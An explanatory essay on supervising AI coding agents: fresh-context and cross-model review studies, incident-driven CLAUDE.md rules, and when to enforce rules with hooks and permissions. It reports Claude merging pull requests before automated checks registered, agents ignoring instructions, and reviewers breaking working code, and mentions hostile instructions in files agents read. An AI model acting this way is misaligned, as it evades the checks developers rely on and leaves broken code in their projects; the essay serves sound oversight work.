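A developer can also have another agent review the finished work. Anthropic recommends a reviewer with a fresh context window, which sees the changes and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the changes. It warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, and that acting on every reported gap leads to unnecessary code.

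The advantage of a fresh session is modest. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing and had a model look for them. The score combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that were correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the work. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which wasn't significantly worse than the fresh session. Repeating a review in the same session therefore doesn't seem to help, and the advantage of a fresh session over a single self-review is unproven.

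Some records behind this kind of comparison are also poor. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) used the same review conditions and acknowledges that its same-model sessions have no raw model output. In one run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appear word for word in the script that wrote the results files.

Having a different company's model review code can help or hurt, depending on which model wrote the code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) let the reviewer revise the draft, then counted how many failing solutions the reviewer fixed and how many working ones it broke.

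| Writer | Reviewer | Fixed | Broken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5's reviews of Opus 4.7's code made the results significantly worse than no review. Opus 4.7 was the stronger writer, so its drafts had fewer failures to fix and more working code that a reviewer could break. These experiments measured correctness rather than compliance with project rules, but the risk is the same for any reviewer with permission to edit. It is safer to have the reviewer report problems and to accept a change only if the tests still pass.

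Reviewers can also miss the same errors. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had three Claude models search the repository's documentation three times each for 47 known out-of-date statements. The best model, Sonnet 5.5, found about half of them per run. Its three runs together found 64%, compared with the roughly 87% expected if its misses had been independent. All nine runs missed the same 12 statements, when fewer than one would be expected if misses were independent. Some of those statements were probably hard to detect, since several could be recognised as out of date only from the project's history. Whatever the reason, several reviews that find nothing wrong give a developer less assurance than the same number of independent reviews would.

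### Rules added after each incident

In *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes building a social app with Claude Code and adding a rule to CLAUDE.md after each incident. Meiklejohn added "Logs First, Theories Second" after Claude speculated about errors that the logs already explained, and a "Two-Attempt Rule" after it kept trying variations on one failed approach. A rule in capitals about evidence-based bug fixing came after Claude copied a fix into three working functions, which broke them.

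By March, 202 of the project's 833 commits were fixes, often several in a row for the same feature. The rules didn't end this pattern, and it's unclear whether they helped, because Meiklejohn doesn't compare the rate of fixes before and after any of them.

The missing test mentioned in the title is less clearly disobedience. CLAUDE.md required a test for "every new user-facing behavior", and Claude then wrote 113 tests for new features. None covered posting, the app's main function, but posting already existed when the rule was written. Claude appears to have followed the rule as written but left untested what Meiklejohn cared about most. A check that every new feature comes with a test would not have caught the gap. The direct fix was one test that searches for an album, submits a post and looks for it in the feed.

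Claude also merged changes before any automated check had run. GitHub allowed merges in the few seconds before a new pull request's checks registered, and Claude merged each request immediately after opening it. Some checks later failed on code that was already in the main branch. Meiklejohn noticed the problem because the merged requests showed no checks at all.

The repository apparently blocked merging only on checks that had already appeared. GitHub can instead require a named check to pass, which blocks merging even before that check has started. This works only if the agent's account lacks permission to bypass the requirement. Developers who rely on a lockfile check can test for this gap by trying to merge a pull request immediately after opening it.

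### How much to enforce

If an agent installs a package once every working day and follows the pnpm rule 95% of the time, it breaks the rule about once a month. That is tolerable when the mistake affects a lockfile, but a rule against deleting a database needs stricter enforcement. Anthropic likewise recommends using instructions for guidance and hooks or permissions for anything that must never happen. It says prompted rules can fail in long sessions, in ambiguous situations, or when a file the agent reads contains hostile instructions.

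DAPLab, a research group at Columbia, goes further and attributes most failures of agent-built software to rules that aren't binding. But its own remedies blur the line between advice and enforcement. It recommends putting the relevant policies at the top of each prompt and having the agent tick off steps in a plan file. An agent can ignore the policies or tick off steps it hasn't done, so neither remedy enforces rules the way a hook does.

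In a small direct comparison by Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, Sonnet 5.5 left outdated counts in the documentation after adding a new skill. This happened in all three runs without an automated check. With the check, it corrected the counts in both runs that it completed. A written rule about estimating running times made no difference to the older Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs with or without it. The two tests involved different failures and different models, so they only illustrate the contrast between an automated check and a written rule.

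The opposing view is that better models will make most of these workarounds unnecessary. At Meta, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions in 13.2% of sessions, compared with 18.7% for Sonnet 4.5, and several failures Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had seen earlier didn't recur on a newer model. Every hook also needs upkeep and can block legitimate work. One of Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's fixes, a timer that kept copies of the repository in sync, caused conflicts during agents' sessions until a further fix resolved them.

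But improvement isn't uniform. Opus 4.5 got stuck repeating itself more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and in McMillan's experiment Opus 4.6 followed the comment rule less often than Sonnet 4.6. Some failures, such as outdated documentation, come from changes in the project rather than from how the model tends to behave, and the stale counts came back even with a current model.

Shortening the file is an even weaker alternative. McMillan found no detectable effect from it, and in practice the rules tend to move elsewhere. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi capped the length of AGENTS.md, the file shrank from a peak of 3,543 words to 1,435, but the total rule text, including skills and files in subfolders, still tripled over the six weeks, from 4,921 words to 15,122.

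The choice between a written instruction and a scripted guard therefore depends less on how good models become than on how much harm one failure does and how easily a script can detect it. A script can easily enforce a ban on npm or on force-pushing, though the ban on force-pushing matters far more. A preference for simple functions is hard to check and not disastrous to break, so it can remain a written instruction. After a model upgrade, a developer can replay old failures to find instructions that no longer have any effect. But a replay without failures is a poor reason to remove a guard against destructive commands. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's replay of the destructive reset, no run attempted the command, so the guard was never tested.
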